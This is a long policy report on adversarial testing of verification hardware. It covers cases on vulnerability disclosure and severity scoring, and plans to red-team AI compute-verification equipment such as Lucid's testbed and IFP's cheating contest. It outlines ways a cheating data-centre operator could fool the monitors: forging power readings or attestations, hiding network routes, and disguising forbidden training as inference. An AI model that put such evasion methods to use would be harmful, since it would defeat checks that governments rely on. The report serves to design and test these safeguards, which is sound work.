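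The judge also criticised the researchers for insisting on their publication date. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, two specialists at Royal Holloway, replied in an essay that the law blog barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length. In their field, "responsible disclosure" means telling the maker privately and setting a publication date at the start, typically six weeks later for software and six months for hardware. The deadline gives companies an incentive to act. The judge's definition left out the deadline, so he saw the researchers' refusal to wait as irresponsible.

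Volkswagen would probably not have won in the Netherlands, according to Communications of the ACM. That is plausible, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The Radboud group had worked out the MIFARE algorithm from the cards' behaviour, after other researchers had announced part of the result. In the Megamos case, a Dutch judge would also have had to consider the software's doubtful origin. Both decisions were provisional, made without a full examination of the evidence.

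A breaker who works under contract can avoid much of this dispute, because the contract can provide lawful access to the design and set a publication date before anyone knows how embarrassing the findings will be.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

The algorithm in a MIFARE or Megamos chip is part of the circuit, so the only complete repair is a new chip, whereas a software company can send its customers a repair overnight. NXP said that some users would need years to change their systems. Verdult and colleagues concluded that correcting the central flaw in Megamos would require a complete redesign of the cipher. Their other two attacks relied on badly configured chips, and they understood that the manufacturer had acted against these. Even devices that run software may be impossible to update, as was the case for YubiKeys with Infineon's faulty library.

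A better part often costs very little compared with replacing a weak one later. Verdult and colleagues put the price difference between a weak chip and a better one at no more than a dollar, in cars that could cost over $50,000. In a warhead detector, the new part would cost less than the work that followed, because both states would have to authenticate and certify the changed device again. The host would also get another opportunity to interfere with it.

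Procedures can reduce the risk until flawed hardware is replaced. Dutch ministries strengthened building security within days of the MIFARE warning, years before anyone could replace all the cards. An inspectorate could add a second seal of a different type or visit more often while it waits for new equipment. To do so, it must hear about the flaw promptly, even when the builder has no repair to offer.

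### From the first report to the public notice

Two international standards describe how a company should deal with reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers its dealings with outsiders, mainly receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the company's own work between those two points. For a flaw in verification hardware, the process could run as follows:

1. **Receipt.** The builder gives breakers a secure way to send reports and acknowledges each one. The inspectorate should get a copy at the same time, so that the builder cannot quietly set it aside.
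2. **Reproduction.** The builder repeats the attack on its own samples and checks whether related products have the same flaw. With hardware it may need samples from several production batches.
3. **Severity.** The builder and the inspectorate estimate what an attacker could achieve and how easily, then decide how urgent the problem is.
4. **Remediation.** The builder changes the design, or the inspectorate changes its procedures or withdraws the device.
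5. **Retest.** The standards expect the company to test its own remedy. For verification hardware the original breaker should attack the repaired device, and ideally a second team should too, because the repair may have introduced a new weakness.
6. **Advisory.** The builder tells users which models have the flaw, how serious it is and what to do.

The standards allow for a coordinator, a third party who passes information between the finder of a flaw and several companies. A coordinator might have helped with Megamos, where Volkswagen learned of the flaw roughly six months after its supplier's supplier did. A treaty inspectorate could keep a list of everyone who makes, installs or relies on each component, so that it could notify them all.

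### What the report should contain

Johnston and Garcia asked seal assessors to disclose their effort and conflicts of interest. A report on a successful attack must also give the inspectorate enough information to decide whether it can still trust readings it has already collected. The example in this table is invented.

| Item | What the breaker states | Example for an electronic seal |
|---|---|---|
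| Claim defeated | The exact promise that failed | "The seal records every opening" |
| Access assumed | Time with the device, documents and inside help | Four days alone with the seal, and full drawings |
| Resources used | Staff, time, money and samples, separately for finding and repeating the attack | Two engineers, 12 weeks and 15 seals to find it; one technician and €3,000 of tools to repeat it |
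| Repeatability | Successes and attempts on fresh devices | 9 of 10 seals |
| Evidence left | Which examinations reveal the attack | The site check found none of the 9; X-rays found 7 |
| Remaining risk | What an attacker could still do after the repair, and until when | 400 old seals stay in service for another year |

Repeatability matters because a state that fears discovery can tolerate few failures. If the attack succeeds on 90% of seals, the chance of opening ten without a failure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. After nine successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%.

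The inspectorate can use the entry on evidence to decide how to review its past inspections. In the example, it could X-ray seals it has already removed and would have a good chance of finding any attacked in this way. If no examination could reveal the attack, the inspectorate would have to reconsider every conclusion that rested on those seals alone.

The report needs enough detail for the builder to reproduce the attack, but few people need that detail. The breaker can put it in a separate annex with its own distribution list and write the rest of the report so that the inspectorate's managers and both governments can read it.

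### Severity scores that assume a loyal owner

Companies usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. The score is lower when an attacker needs physical access or an existing account, because outsiders seldom have either. This makes sense for an office computer but not for a seal or network tap in the prover's building.

Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a flaw that lets an attacker falsify a device's readings, without exposing any secrets or stopping the device, scores 7.5 (high) if the attack is easy and works over a network. The same attack scores 4.6 (medium) if the attacker has to touch the device, and 3.9 (low) if the attacker also needs an administrator's account, which the host's technicians might have. The flaw most useful to a cheating host therefore gets the lowest priority. Version 4.0 also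 treats physical access as the greatest obstacle.

CVSS lets users adjust a score to their own circumstances, so an inspectorate could set physical access to count as no obstacle. But CVSS does not measure whether an attack leaves evidence, which may matter most to a state that wants to avoid detection. An inspectorate would do better to rank flaws by whether the host could carry out the attack with the access it already has, and whether any examination would reveal it afterwards.

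### When a government would rather keep the flaw

The Radboud researchers wanted to publish, but a breaker who works for a government may have orders not to. Suppose two states inspect each other's warheads with the same kind of detector, and one state's breakers find a way to make it accept a fake. If they report the flaw, the builder repairs it, but if they tell only their own government, it could use the flaw to cheat. The government would be just as tempted to keep quiet about a flaw that leaked the other side's design secrets.

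The United States has a general procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws its agencies find in technology. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not public. A board from intelligence, military and civilian departments weighs the harm others could do with a flaw against its value for spying, policing or military operations. It also considers the effects on companies and on relations with other countries. The government may disclose the flaw, share only a way to reduce the risk, or keep the flaw secret and review the decision later.

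This process at least gives defenders a place in the discussion, but all its members serve one government. The treaty partner has no vote and does not learn that a decision was made. The charter also exempts some flaws that the government learns about under agreements with outside partners. A breaker's government could follow the process and still keep secret a flaw that undermines the treaty.

Self-interest sometimes favours disclosure. A government that keeps quiet about a flaw leaves its own inspectors exposed to attack if the other state finds it too. If the other state has a 30% chance of finding it each year, the chance of it doing so within three years is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But a government that plans to cheat next month may accept that risk, so the states should agree on disclosure rules before testing starts. They have at least three options.

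The breaker could notify both parties at the same time, so that neither gets a head start. But the host would then learn how to cheat before a repair exists. The first notice could instead name the device and the claim that failed, without giving the method. The inspectorate could then stop relying on that device until it had added other checks. The risk is wider for equipment like the IAEA's seals, because a method disclosed to one host might work in every other country that uses them.

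Under escrow, a third party such as a neutral laboratory would hold the full report and release it under agreed conditions. This would prevent a breaker's employer from destroying or altering the report. But both states would have to trust the third party, and intelligence services would want to steal its collection of working attacks. Splitting the decryption key between several holders would make theft harder, but one holder could then block a legitimate release unless decryption required only some of the parts.

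Sealing a finding and fixing its release date requires less trust. While the injunction was in force, Verdult and colleagues published a hash of their banned paper. A hash is a short code calculated from a document's text. It reveals nothing useful about a long document, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has changed it. A breaker could give both states such a hash on the day of the discovery. If the finding is short, the breaker should first add a long random number to the text, or the recipients could test guesses until one matched.

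Removing even one sentence changes a paper's hash, so the Megamos paper published in 2015 under the settlement cannot match the 2013 hash. Breakers who expect to redact something should hash each section separately. A hash also cannot force anyone to release the document, so a sealed finding still needs escrow or a breaker who will keep to the release date. The agreement should specify who can postpone that date and how many times, since a state that benefits from the flaw will keep asking for more time.

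### Publication or secrecy

NXP made a serious case for secrecy. According to the legal news service Out-Law, it argued that exploiting the algorithm still took considerable expertise but would become easy once attack software and equipment were public. Volkswagen similarly feared that publication would make car theft easier. The argument is strongest when no repair exists, because publication then helps attackers immediately while defenders need years to replace the hardware.

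The argument is weaker if attackers already know the secret. Anyone could buy the software containing the Megamos algorithm for €1,000. SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008) reports the Radboud researchers' point that copies of the MIFARE chip had been available since 2004. Moshirnia's *No Security Through Obscurity* quotes a similar remark about locks from 1853, that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them".

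Publication also puts pressure on companies to fix flaws. Kendra Albert has warned that disclosure agreements can silence researchers while companies leave the flaws in place (Schneier on Security, *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*). The threat of a lawsuit may also keep people from looking for flaws at all. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Above the Parapets*, studied researchers' experiences of legal risk and found that overbroad anti-hacking laws discourage good-faith research.

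Neither dispute shows how much harm publication does. Accounts of the disputes do not report how many frauds followed the MIFARE paper or how many thefts the two-year delay in publishing the Megamos paper prevented. The delay did not lead to a full repair, since the cipher still had its central weakness when the paper came out.

The users of verification hardware are few and known, so an inspectorate can warn them all privately, whereas the Dutch government could hardly have reached every organisation that used MIFARE cards without a public announcement. But the builder faces less commercial pressure to fix flaws, because its customers may have no alternative supplier. Governments can also classify an embarrassing result, and permanent secrecy would leave citizens and other states relying on an agreement whose verification hardware had failed.

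Radboud's handling of MIFARE suggests a workable compromise. The university warned of the flaw five days after discovering it but waited seven months to publish the method of attack. An inspectorate could promptly announce that a named device has failed a test, how serious the failure is and whether a repair exists. It could withhold the method until it has replaced the device or a fixed date arrives. That delay may have to become shorter because, as Lawfare observes, AI tools are speeding up the discovery of flaws, and a method that once stayed secret for two years may not stay secret as long now.

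## Adversarial tests of AI compute verification hardware

No AI agreement yet depends on equipment that checks how a data centre uses its chips, so outsiders can still attack that equipment before anyone relies on it. In 2026 the company Lucid Computing announced a testbed for such attacks. The same year, a Washington think tank proposed a contest that would pay teams to cheat on mock agreements without being detected. Both are still plans, and they differ on who should attack the equipment and what the attackers should gain.

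### What there is to attack

An agreement on AI might restrict where chips are, what work they do or which model they run. For example, it might let a data centre use a finished model to answer users' questions (inference) but not train a new one. The operator (the prover) declares what its chips did, and the verifier compares the declaration with evidence from the hardware.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) separates three questions: whether the chips ran the declared work, whether that work complied with the rules, and whether the operator has undeclared chips. The paper's method supplies raw evidence of how chips were used, which helps answer the first two questions but not the third. A breaker could forge that evidence, or leave it intact and disguise forbidden training as permitted inference. Testing only the recording device would not detect the disguised training.

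Designers propose five main kinds of evidence, and a cheating operator would need something different to defeat each of them.

| Method | Evidence | What a cheating operator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | A record of data passing between chips | A route that the tap does not cover |
| Power sensor | Electricity use over time | Training that draws power like inference, or false readings |
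| Chip attestation | A signed statement about the software or model on a chip | The signing key, or a change that the statement misses |
| Secure enclosure | Signs that someone has opened the server | An opening that leaves no trace |
| Recomputation | Repeats of a sample of the declared jobs | Control of the record, or advance knowledge of the sample |

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the contest, power readings are useful because training and inference draw power differently. Training usually draws more and produces large, coordinated peaks, because thousands of chips work in step, while inference draws power more evenly. Nobody knows whether this difference would still be detectable if an operator tried to hide it. IFP expects that hiding it may be possible but costly.

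Recomputation relies on sampling, since repeating every job would require a second data centre. *Fides*, an open-source software simulation, includes a device that inserts one training step into otherwise legitimate periods of inference. The simulated checker has about a 46% chance of detecting this in any one period. Over ten periods, the chance rises to 1 − 0.54¹⁰, or about 99.8%. The device must commit to a complete record before the checker reveals which entries it will inspect, so the device cannot falsify only the entries that the checker will skip.

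The calculation assumes that the record is complete. A second method in *Fides* detected the same attack in all 20 trials, but it too can only find forbidden steps that the device has recorded. The developers also wrote both the attack and the detector, and they say the part that distinguishes training from inference is not adversarially robust. Their simulation is useful for checking the mathematics, but an adversarial tester would start by trying to keep the training step out of the record.

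### Lucid's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the company's plan to fit verification equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters. The equipment will operate alongside real work. Within 18 months, Lucid wants a complete system installed in a working data centre, "with a competent team having been paid to break it".

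The first version will test three claims: where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded. It combines several kinds of evidence:

1. A control module starts before the rest of the server and checks its firmware, the basic software that runs its components. The module also gives the server an identity that auditors can match to a location, and it signs the power readings.
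2. The server's processors attest which software is running and which model is loaded.
3. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic restrict what enters and leaves. They record facts about the traffic but not its contents.
4. A separate computer, the Assurance Node, compares all these signals with the operator's signed list of jobs. It then applies the agreed rules and issues a receipt linked to the earlier ones.

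Lucid argues that overlapping checks keep a breach of one layer from compromising the whole system, but this is true only if the layers fail independently. The control module provides the server's identity and also signs the power readings, so an attacker who controlled it could falsify evidence for two of the three claims. Every signal also passes through the Assurance Node. A good red team would test the control module and the Assurance Node first.

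The red team's announced targets include replacement firmware, forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes, flooding, side channels and physical tampering. Side channels are unintended signals, such as changes in timing or power use, that can reveal secrets. Physical tampering is a particularly useful target for Lucid to include because processor manufacturers exclude some physical attacks from their own threat models.

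Lucid builds and repairs the equipment. The institute decides how to attack it, and Lucid does not review the test plan beforehand, which guards against a leak like the one at Y-12. The two sides must agree on publication rules before testing starts and must publish negative findings too, so Lucid cannot keep an unwelcome report confidential as voting machine makers could. Lucid knows the general list of targets because it published them, but a category such as "physical tampering" does little to help a builder prepare for a particular attack.

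### The acceptance targets

Lucid will judge the project by four targets:

- Estimates of computing work from power readings are within 10% of benchmarks for the H100.
- The system detects an unauthorised change in the chips' location.
- The system detects network traffic above approved thresholds.
- Lucid repairs every vulnerability rated high or critical that the test cycle finds.

None of these directly covers the third claim, about which model the chips have loaded. A red team could make the system attest to the wrong model, and the project would still meet its targets if Lucid repaired the flaw or if the flaw had a low enough rating.

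The target of 10% error is less acceptable on a large cluster than on a small one. On 16 chips, a 10% error equals the work of 1.6 chips, but on 100,000 chips it equals the work of 10,000, enough for a large training run. Random errors would partly cancel out across so many chips, but a consistent error would not. An operator who learned that the estimate was too low for one type of work could exploit this on every server. Meeting the target also means little unless Lucid measures the error while the red team is trying to falsify the readings.

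The location target has no required success rate. Suppose the red team moves chips *n* times and the system notices every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the lowest detection rate *r* that remains plausible is given by

rⁿ = 0.05

After three detections out of three, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%. After ten out of ten, it could be as low as 74%. The red team would need to record 59 detections without a miss to support a claim of at least 95%. These figures assume that all attempts are equally difficult to detect, whereas real attackers learn from each failure. Lucid should also report false alarms, since a system that raised an alarm every hour would detect every move.

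For network traffic, the value of the test depends heavily on the threshold. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, someone could steal a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in about 28 hours without exceeding it. The red team will also look for hidden routes, but the target covers only traffic above the threshold, so a system could meet it and still miss a slow theft.

The repair target is the weakest because it is easiest to meet with a poor red team, which gives a project manager a reason to prefer one. Lucid meets the target automatically if the breakers find nothing, but misses it if excellent breakers find 20 serious flaws and Lucid repairs only 19.

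Severity ratings could also exclude some of the most important attacks. Under CVSS 3.1, the usual severity scale, a "high" rating starts at 7.0, but an attack that requires touching the device scores at most 6.8 unless it does damage beyond the vulnerable component. If the testbed uses these scores unadjusted, Lucid could meet its target without repairing many of the flaws that physical attacks exploit. An operator who disguises training as inference might not exploit any catalogued software flaw. Other flaws may be in processors that Lucid did not make and cannot repair.

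Lucid could keep the repair target and also measure the red team's ability. Someone outside both teams could plant ten flaws in the equipment before the test. If the red team found only two of them, a short list of genuine flaws would be weak evidence that the equipment had few.

### Who chooses and pays the breakers

Lucid says that the institute has technical authority over the tests, but does not say who will select or pay the breakers. The arrangement could therefore meet the IEEE's criteria for technical and managerial independence but not for financial independence. A separate fund that neither Lucid nor the institute could reduce would provide financial independence.

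The institute is independent of Lucid but not neutral. It operates the cluster, so in a real agreement it would be the prover. Operating the cluster gives it useful inside knowledge, and it has an interest in finding leaks because its own data are at risk. It has less reason to search hard for ways to cheat, because it gains nothing from a false reading. It also volunteered to host the project, so its staff may want the system to succeed.

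The institute might also reasonably refuse to allow flooding attacks, which could interrupt other researchers' jobs, or physical attacks, which could ruin an expensive server. A state attacking equipment in its own data centre could accept these losses. American nuclear plant owners will face a similar conflict when they lead drills at their own plants.

These problems could be fixed without changing the host. An outside team could choose the attacks, while the institute's engineers supplied the inside knowledge that a cheating operator would have. The published report could list every attack the host refused and why. Spare servers that run no real work would let the testers try destructive attacks.

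Lucid acknowledges that its sixteen-chip testbed is far smaller than a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved the problem of scaling to 100,000 chips, and that the equipment cannot detect chips that an operator never declared. It calls the design "not a treaty-grade verification stack". One test cycle is too little to support Lucid's further claim that an architecture which withstands the red team will be ready to become a reference design and to scale. Such a result would justify further investment, and a different team should attack the larger version, which will have more taps, more cables and more people with access.

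### What the builders have finished

To show why the testbed is needed, Lucid cites a progress report by Amodo Design, a company in Sheffield, England, that is prototyping network taps and recomputation. Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Lucid and *Fides* both summarise the report, and they give the same grade for every item they both mention.

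| Amodo's grade | Work, as Lucid or *Fides* describes it |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for AI outputs that do not repeat exactly |
| Not started | Red-teaming of recomputation; new kinds of tap and bandwidth limits; software and networks that give repeatable results |
| Not on track | Security of recomputation servers; reporting of results; assurance that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; detection of side channels |
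| Uncertain | Proof that an operator has wiped a chip's memory |

*Fides* also gives totals of four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. They add up to 18 rather than 17, so at least one of these totals is wrong.

Researchers have made the most progress on algorithms, which they can develop on ordinary computers, and the least on installing and protecting equipment in a building that the prover controls. The earlier cases suggest that a state would concentrate its attack on the equipment's installation and physical protection. The Soviet typewriter implants worked without breaking a cipher, and the Los Alamos team defeated seals without advanced mathematics.

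Amodo has an interest in these grades because it builds verification equipment and benefits when funders see unfinished work. But IFP also says that no AI verification technology is mature and that most of the promising ones have not become working prototypes.

Red-teaming is graded "not started" partly because there is no recomputation server to attack. Red teams can still attack a design, and Cankaya published a reference architecture in the hope that "red-teaming on the drawing board" would improve it before anyone tested it in a laboratory. Seal assessors recommended this kind of early involvement. As with seals, the final positive result should come from people who did not take part in the early red-teaming.

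### A contest with prizes for cheating

IFP proposes a consortium for AI verification, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. One of its projects would be an "adversarial grand challenge", in which national AI institutes, AI companies and others would submit designs, and a panel would attack the designs on paper and select the best.

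Each selected team would receive a budget for developing verification technology and a small cluster, drawing perhaps less than a megawatt of power. The team would have to run real AI work on the cluster. The teams would then make mock agreements with each other, such as a promise to do inference but no initial training of models. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement undetected and to teams that proved a rival had broken one.

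This design reduces the risk of a half-hearted attack more than Lucid's does. Wackenhut's mock attackers at nuclear plants had little reason to exceed the regulator's minimum standard, whereas a team in the contest would lose money by holding back. Rival teams would also have little reason to warn each other of their plans. Two teams could still agree to overlook each other's cheating and share the prizes, so the judges would need their own way to check for cheating.

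The judges would also have to know about cheating that nobody else detected. A team could give them a sealed description of its planned cheating before starting, so that it could not invent a success afterwards.

False accusations need a penalty, because otherwise the best strategy would be to accuse everyone. Let *A* be the prize for a correct accusation, *F* the fine for a false one, and *p* the accuser's estimate of the probability that the rival cheated. On average, a team gains by making the accusation when

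p × A > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (A + F)

A team should accuse when it is more than 50% sure if the fine for a false accusation equals the prize for a correct one, and when it is more than 80% sure if the fine is four times the prize. The 80% threshold is closer to what a treaty would need, because false accusations could destroy the agreement. IFP does not propose specific prizes or fines, but their size would strongly affect how useful the contest is as a rehearsal.

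A team that found an excellent attack would want to keep it secret until the next round, just as a state would save it for the next treaty. This would hinder the race IFP hopes for, in which builders keep improving their safeguards in response to new attacks. The organisers could withhold most of each prize until the winner had explained the attack and another team had repeated it.

IFP concedes that no mock contest would match the best state attackers. Contestants could not blackmail a rival's employee, and they would probably not uncover a hidden function inserted at a chip factory. IFP gives this as a reason for having experts attack the designs on paper as well. It also proposes a separate pilot data centre, where US intelligence agencies and other highly skilled teams would try to fool the verification hardware.

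According to IFP, one advanced AI server for this work can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions. IFP therefore wants companies to contribute equipment and suggests using the same testbeds first for developers and later for the contest. It also suggests cheaper prizes for narrow problems, such as using power and temperature readings to tell training from inference. That may be trivial when nobody is trying to disguise the workload, so IFP would focus those prizes on resistance to tampering.

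IFP says that Lucid and others are already developing the idea of a grand challenge. If Lucid helped to run the contest, it should not also enter its own equipment or judge attacks on it. In a field this small, the same people can easily end up as organisers, contestants and judges.

### Can such a small field supply breakers?

IFP says that, even by an optimistic measure, "barely 50 people" work on technical AI verification worldwide. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton puts the number at about 15 full-time engineers, counts fewer than a dozen projects, and estimates that total spending on verification for international agreements has been below £15 million. Milton runs Amodo and wants the British government to fund this work, an interest he acknowledges.

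Workshop attendance is less discouraging. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that about 40 people attended a meeting in Berkeley, California, on verifying AI treaties. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May 2026. The figures are compatible, because the May workshop covered a broader subject and people can attend for a day without working on verification full time.

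The field has too few engineers to staff a separate red team for each project on its own. Twelve projects with three breakers each would need 36 people, more than twice the 15 engineers in Milton's estimate. Moving even a third of those engineers from building to testing would also delay the equipment they were supposed to test.

But breakers don't need to be specialists in AI verification. Most of the targets on Lucid's list, including firmware, side channels and physical tampering, are ordinary work for hardware security researchers. California's review of voting machines deliberately included security experts who were new to voting systems, and NinjaLab broke a widely certified chip library without access to its source code. Some suitable breakers may already be interested, since the May workshop ran alongside a major computer security conference and *Workshop on Assurance and Verification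 of AI Development (AViD)* lists evaluating verification systems against evasion and spoofing among its topics.

The cost looks manageable too. If five outside specialists each cost £150,000 a year, six months of their time would cost £375,000, less than 4% of the £10 million that Milton suggests for a modest British programme. Test hardware would be an additional cost, perhaps larger than the salaries, but sponsors could reuse much of it for later teams.

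A hardware specialist may know how to tamper with a power sensor but not how to reorganise a training run so that it looks like inference. Milton suggests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could try to disguise training this way on pilots such as the one Amodo is building in Sheffield. Tests by outside hardware breakers and an institute's AI specialists would need few of the field's own staff.

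Testers who can imitate a state attacker are the hardest to find. Milton thinks red-teaming will eventually need experience of attack and defence at the level of national cyber agencies. Many people with that experience work for governments and cannot publish what they know. Early tests can do without them, since less experienced testers will probably find plenty of flaws in first prototypes, but their absence would be a serious problem when a treaty was about to come into force.

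Independence is also difficult in a small field, because its members attend the same workshops, read each other's designs and often depend on the same funders. Participants in the Berkeley meeting mostly agreed on what a first working system should contain. This agreement helps builders divide up the work, but they may all make the same mistake, as the laboratories that evaluated Infineon's library may have done. Outsiders would therefore be worth hiring even if the field had 500 people.

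Until there is funding for outside testers, builders could attack each other's prototypes. For example, Amodo could spend a month on Lucid's equipment, and Lucid a month on Amodo's. Each would already understand the subject and might enjoy finding a competitor's mistakes. They might also go easy on each other because their own product would be tested next, so these tests should come before an outside attack, not replace it.

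### Breakers for Washington and Beijing

A capable testing team is of little use to a treaty if one side thinks the other controls it. Washington might trust American intelligence agencies to test a network tap, but Beijing would not accept their assurance that the tap was safe to install. Nor would Washington accept that assurance from a Chinese team, even if Beijing trusted it.

Milton proposes that Britain host joint experiments in which governments and companies attack verification equipment together. He cites the American-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment and mock weapons inspections that Britain held at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to test whether it could prove compliance without exposing secrets. British data centres could host similar exercises. He also wants AISI to develop verification technology and fund others to build it. AISI would then need outsiders to attack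 anything it had built or funded.

China might not consider Britain neutral, since it is a close American ally. The international network of national AI institutes would face similar doubts, because its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. IFP recommends that the network collaborate with Chinese institutions on verification techniques. A team of specialists from China and from network members such as Singapore and Kenya might be easier for both sides to accept, but it would still need skills and access that the great powers usually keep to themselves.

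Cankaya's plan for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would make the problem smaller by retrofitting existing data centres with components that each need the trust of only one side, whereas joint design tries to produce a device that both sides trust. Network taps record the traffic, and a cluster that can send out very little data reruns a sample of the jobs. An online version of the plan is titled *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*.

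If the design works, the two countries don't have to agree on one red team, because each government can rely on its own experts to test for what worries it most. The verifier's team can test whether a cheating operator could feed the system false traffic or predict which jobs it will sample, and the prover's team can test whether secrets could leak through the verification cluster.

The prover's breakers would have the harder job, because a very small leak may be enough. If the cluster could secretly send out one kilobit a second, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a 3,000-character page describing a valuable training method would take about 24 seconds. A limit on the leak rate that fully protects a model may therefore do almost nothing to protect the ideas behind it, so breakers should test the protection of each separately.

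Both sides would still depend on some of the same things, including the cables, the placement of the taps and the locked room around the cluster. Neither could fully test these alone. Cankaya reports that participants in Berkeley considered it especially difficult to move confidential data into the verification facility and, relatedly, to keep both sides away from sensitive components there. A joint exercise would be most useful for these parts, because each side could watch the other try to get past protections that both need.

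A joint exercise would not reveal the best attack methods. A country that demonstrated a secret method in front of its rival would lose the chance to use it elsewhere and would help the rival defend itself. Each side would probably show only widely known methods and keep the others for private tests at home. Even if an agreement required both sides to report the results of their private tests, neither could easily tell whether the other had complied.

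These obstacles are a reason to involve both countries early. IFP acknowledges that American government involvement in developing the technology could make foreign governments trust it less. It says other governments would ideally take part or at least be able to see the work, but it considers speed more important than international support at the start. Putting speed first may produce prototypes sooner, but it could also leave Beijing with a finished American design. Chinese experts would then have to examine every component from scratch and might demand a new design.

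China may also lack people to do this examination. Participants in the Berkeley workshop judged that the community working on AI treaty verification in mainland China was then "essentially nonexistent". China has plenty of chip designers and security engineers who could learn the subject, as outsiders could in the West. IFP suggests that the two governments use their new dialogue on AI to discuss which verification technologies they might use, and in what circumstances. They could also exchange a few inexpensive prototypes at that stage, so that each country's engineers could start taking them apart years before either government has to decide whether to rely on the technologies.

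## What a validation programme should require

A validation programme is the testing a verifier demands before relying on a piece of hardware. The cases so far differ in who controlled the testing and what went unnoticed. In this table, the "builder" in a guard exercise or bank test is the organisation defending itself, and the typewriter entries describe a real attack.

| Case | Builder | Attackers | Who paid them | Who set the scope | Who saw the results | What went unnoticed |
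|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | Companies and governments | Los Alamos team | Agencies and companies | The team and its sponsors | Sponsors; the public saw statistics | Cheap attacks on all 244 designs |
| Warhead detectors | Mostly government laboratories | None reported in the main programmes | Nobody | The builders, who ran demonstrations | Officials | Unknown |
| Y-12 exercise, 2003 | Wackenhut | Other guards | US Department of Energy | The site, with Wackenhut's help | The department | Two predicted weaknesses |
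| Power plant exercises from 2004 | Plant guards, many from Wackenhut | A Wackenhut force | The industry | The NRC | The NRC and the plants | Unknown |
| Tests of significant EU banks | The bank | Outside testers | The bank | The bank, with official approval | The bank and the authority | Not public |
| Voting machine certification before 2007 | Vendors | None; laboratories checked conformity | Vendors paid the laboratories | Federal standards | Vendors and officials | Serious flaws in three systems |
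| California's review, 2007 | Vendors | University teams | The state | The state | The public | Suspected flaws that the teams had no time to confirm |
| Infineon's chips | Infineon | Licensed laboratories | Usually the developer | The developer's security target | The developer and certification bodies | A flaw that lasted over 14 years |
| Embassy typewriters | A commercial manufacturer | Soviet intelligence | The Soviet state | Soviet intelligence | The Soviet state | Implants, for about eight years |
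| MIFARE and Megamos | Chip makers | University researchers | Not the makers | The researchers | The makers, then the public | Weak secret ciphers |
| Lucid's testbed | Lucid | Not yet named | Not yet named | The host institute | The public, under agreed rules | Not yet tested |

### What recurs and where the cases disagree

Most of the failed checks covered the wrong thing or ended too soon. Certification laboratories checked voting machines against a standard, and an inspector in Moscow X-rayed the wrong part of a typewriter. Chip laboratories had about three months to find a flaw that took NinjaLab two years to exploit. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a paid tester found a serious flaw and hid it. Money seems to have mattered mainly because the organisation paying for the test could also choose an easy task.

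The cases give mixed evidence on how much breakers need to know. Breakers defeated Sequoia's machines and Infineon's library without the source code, but outsiders without the drawings may need years, which is too long for a programme with a deadline.

The sources disagree most about whether adversarial testers should join the design work. The VOID-3 label seal supports including them, since assessors worked on it from the start and the IAEA got a better seal. Infineon's case is a reason for caution, because close cooperation may have given chip makers and laboratories the same blind spot. The National Academies committee thought that the greatest value of independent checking came from the interaction between checkers and developers, but warned that checkers inside the development team may unconsciously approve the group's mistakes.

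### Advisers during design and a separate final team

A sponsor can hire advisers to attack early versions and work with the designers, then a different team to attack the finished device and report to the verifier.

Suppose a design has ten serious flaws. If a final team works alone and finds half of them, the sponsor has five late, expensive repairs and five undiscovered flaws. If advisers have already removed six flaws and the final team finds half of the remaining four, the sponsor has two late repairs and two undiscovered flaws. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the advisers would first remove the flaws that are easiest to find. If the final team then found only a quarter of the remaining four, three would go undiscovered.

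The advisers should not issue a verdict, because the builder would be tempted to present it as a pass. The final team should hide its plan from both the advisers and the builder, and should read the advisers' list of weaknesses only after making its own attempt. Nobody should advise on a device and then test it.

Rules that keep testers independent of developers are hard to follow in a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) addresses the same problem in audits of AI companies' safety and security by proposing cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Where long periods would exclude too many experts, it would let recent employees do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. A hardware programme could also let the same person advise on one device and test another.

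Two teams with the same training may miss the same flaws, so the final team should come from a different profession where possible. If specialists in AI verification advised on a network tap, people who attack bank cards for a living could test it. This arrangement best fits the cases, but nobody has compared it with a single team on the same device.

### Appointment and money

The builder should neither choose the breakers nor control their pay. The verifier could choose and pay them, or the parties to an agreement could set up a joint fund. Wackenhut's contract and the certification of voting machines both show why this independence matters, but neither shows how much difference the payments made.

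Better evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and an independent agency repeated a random sample of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants reduced their emissions.

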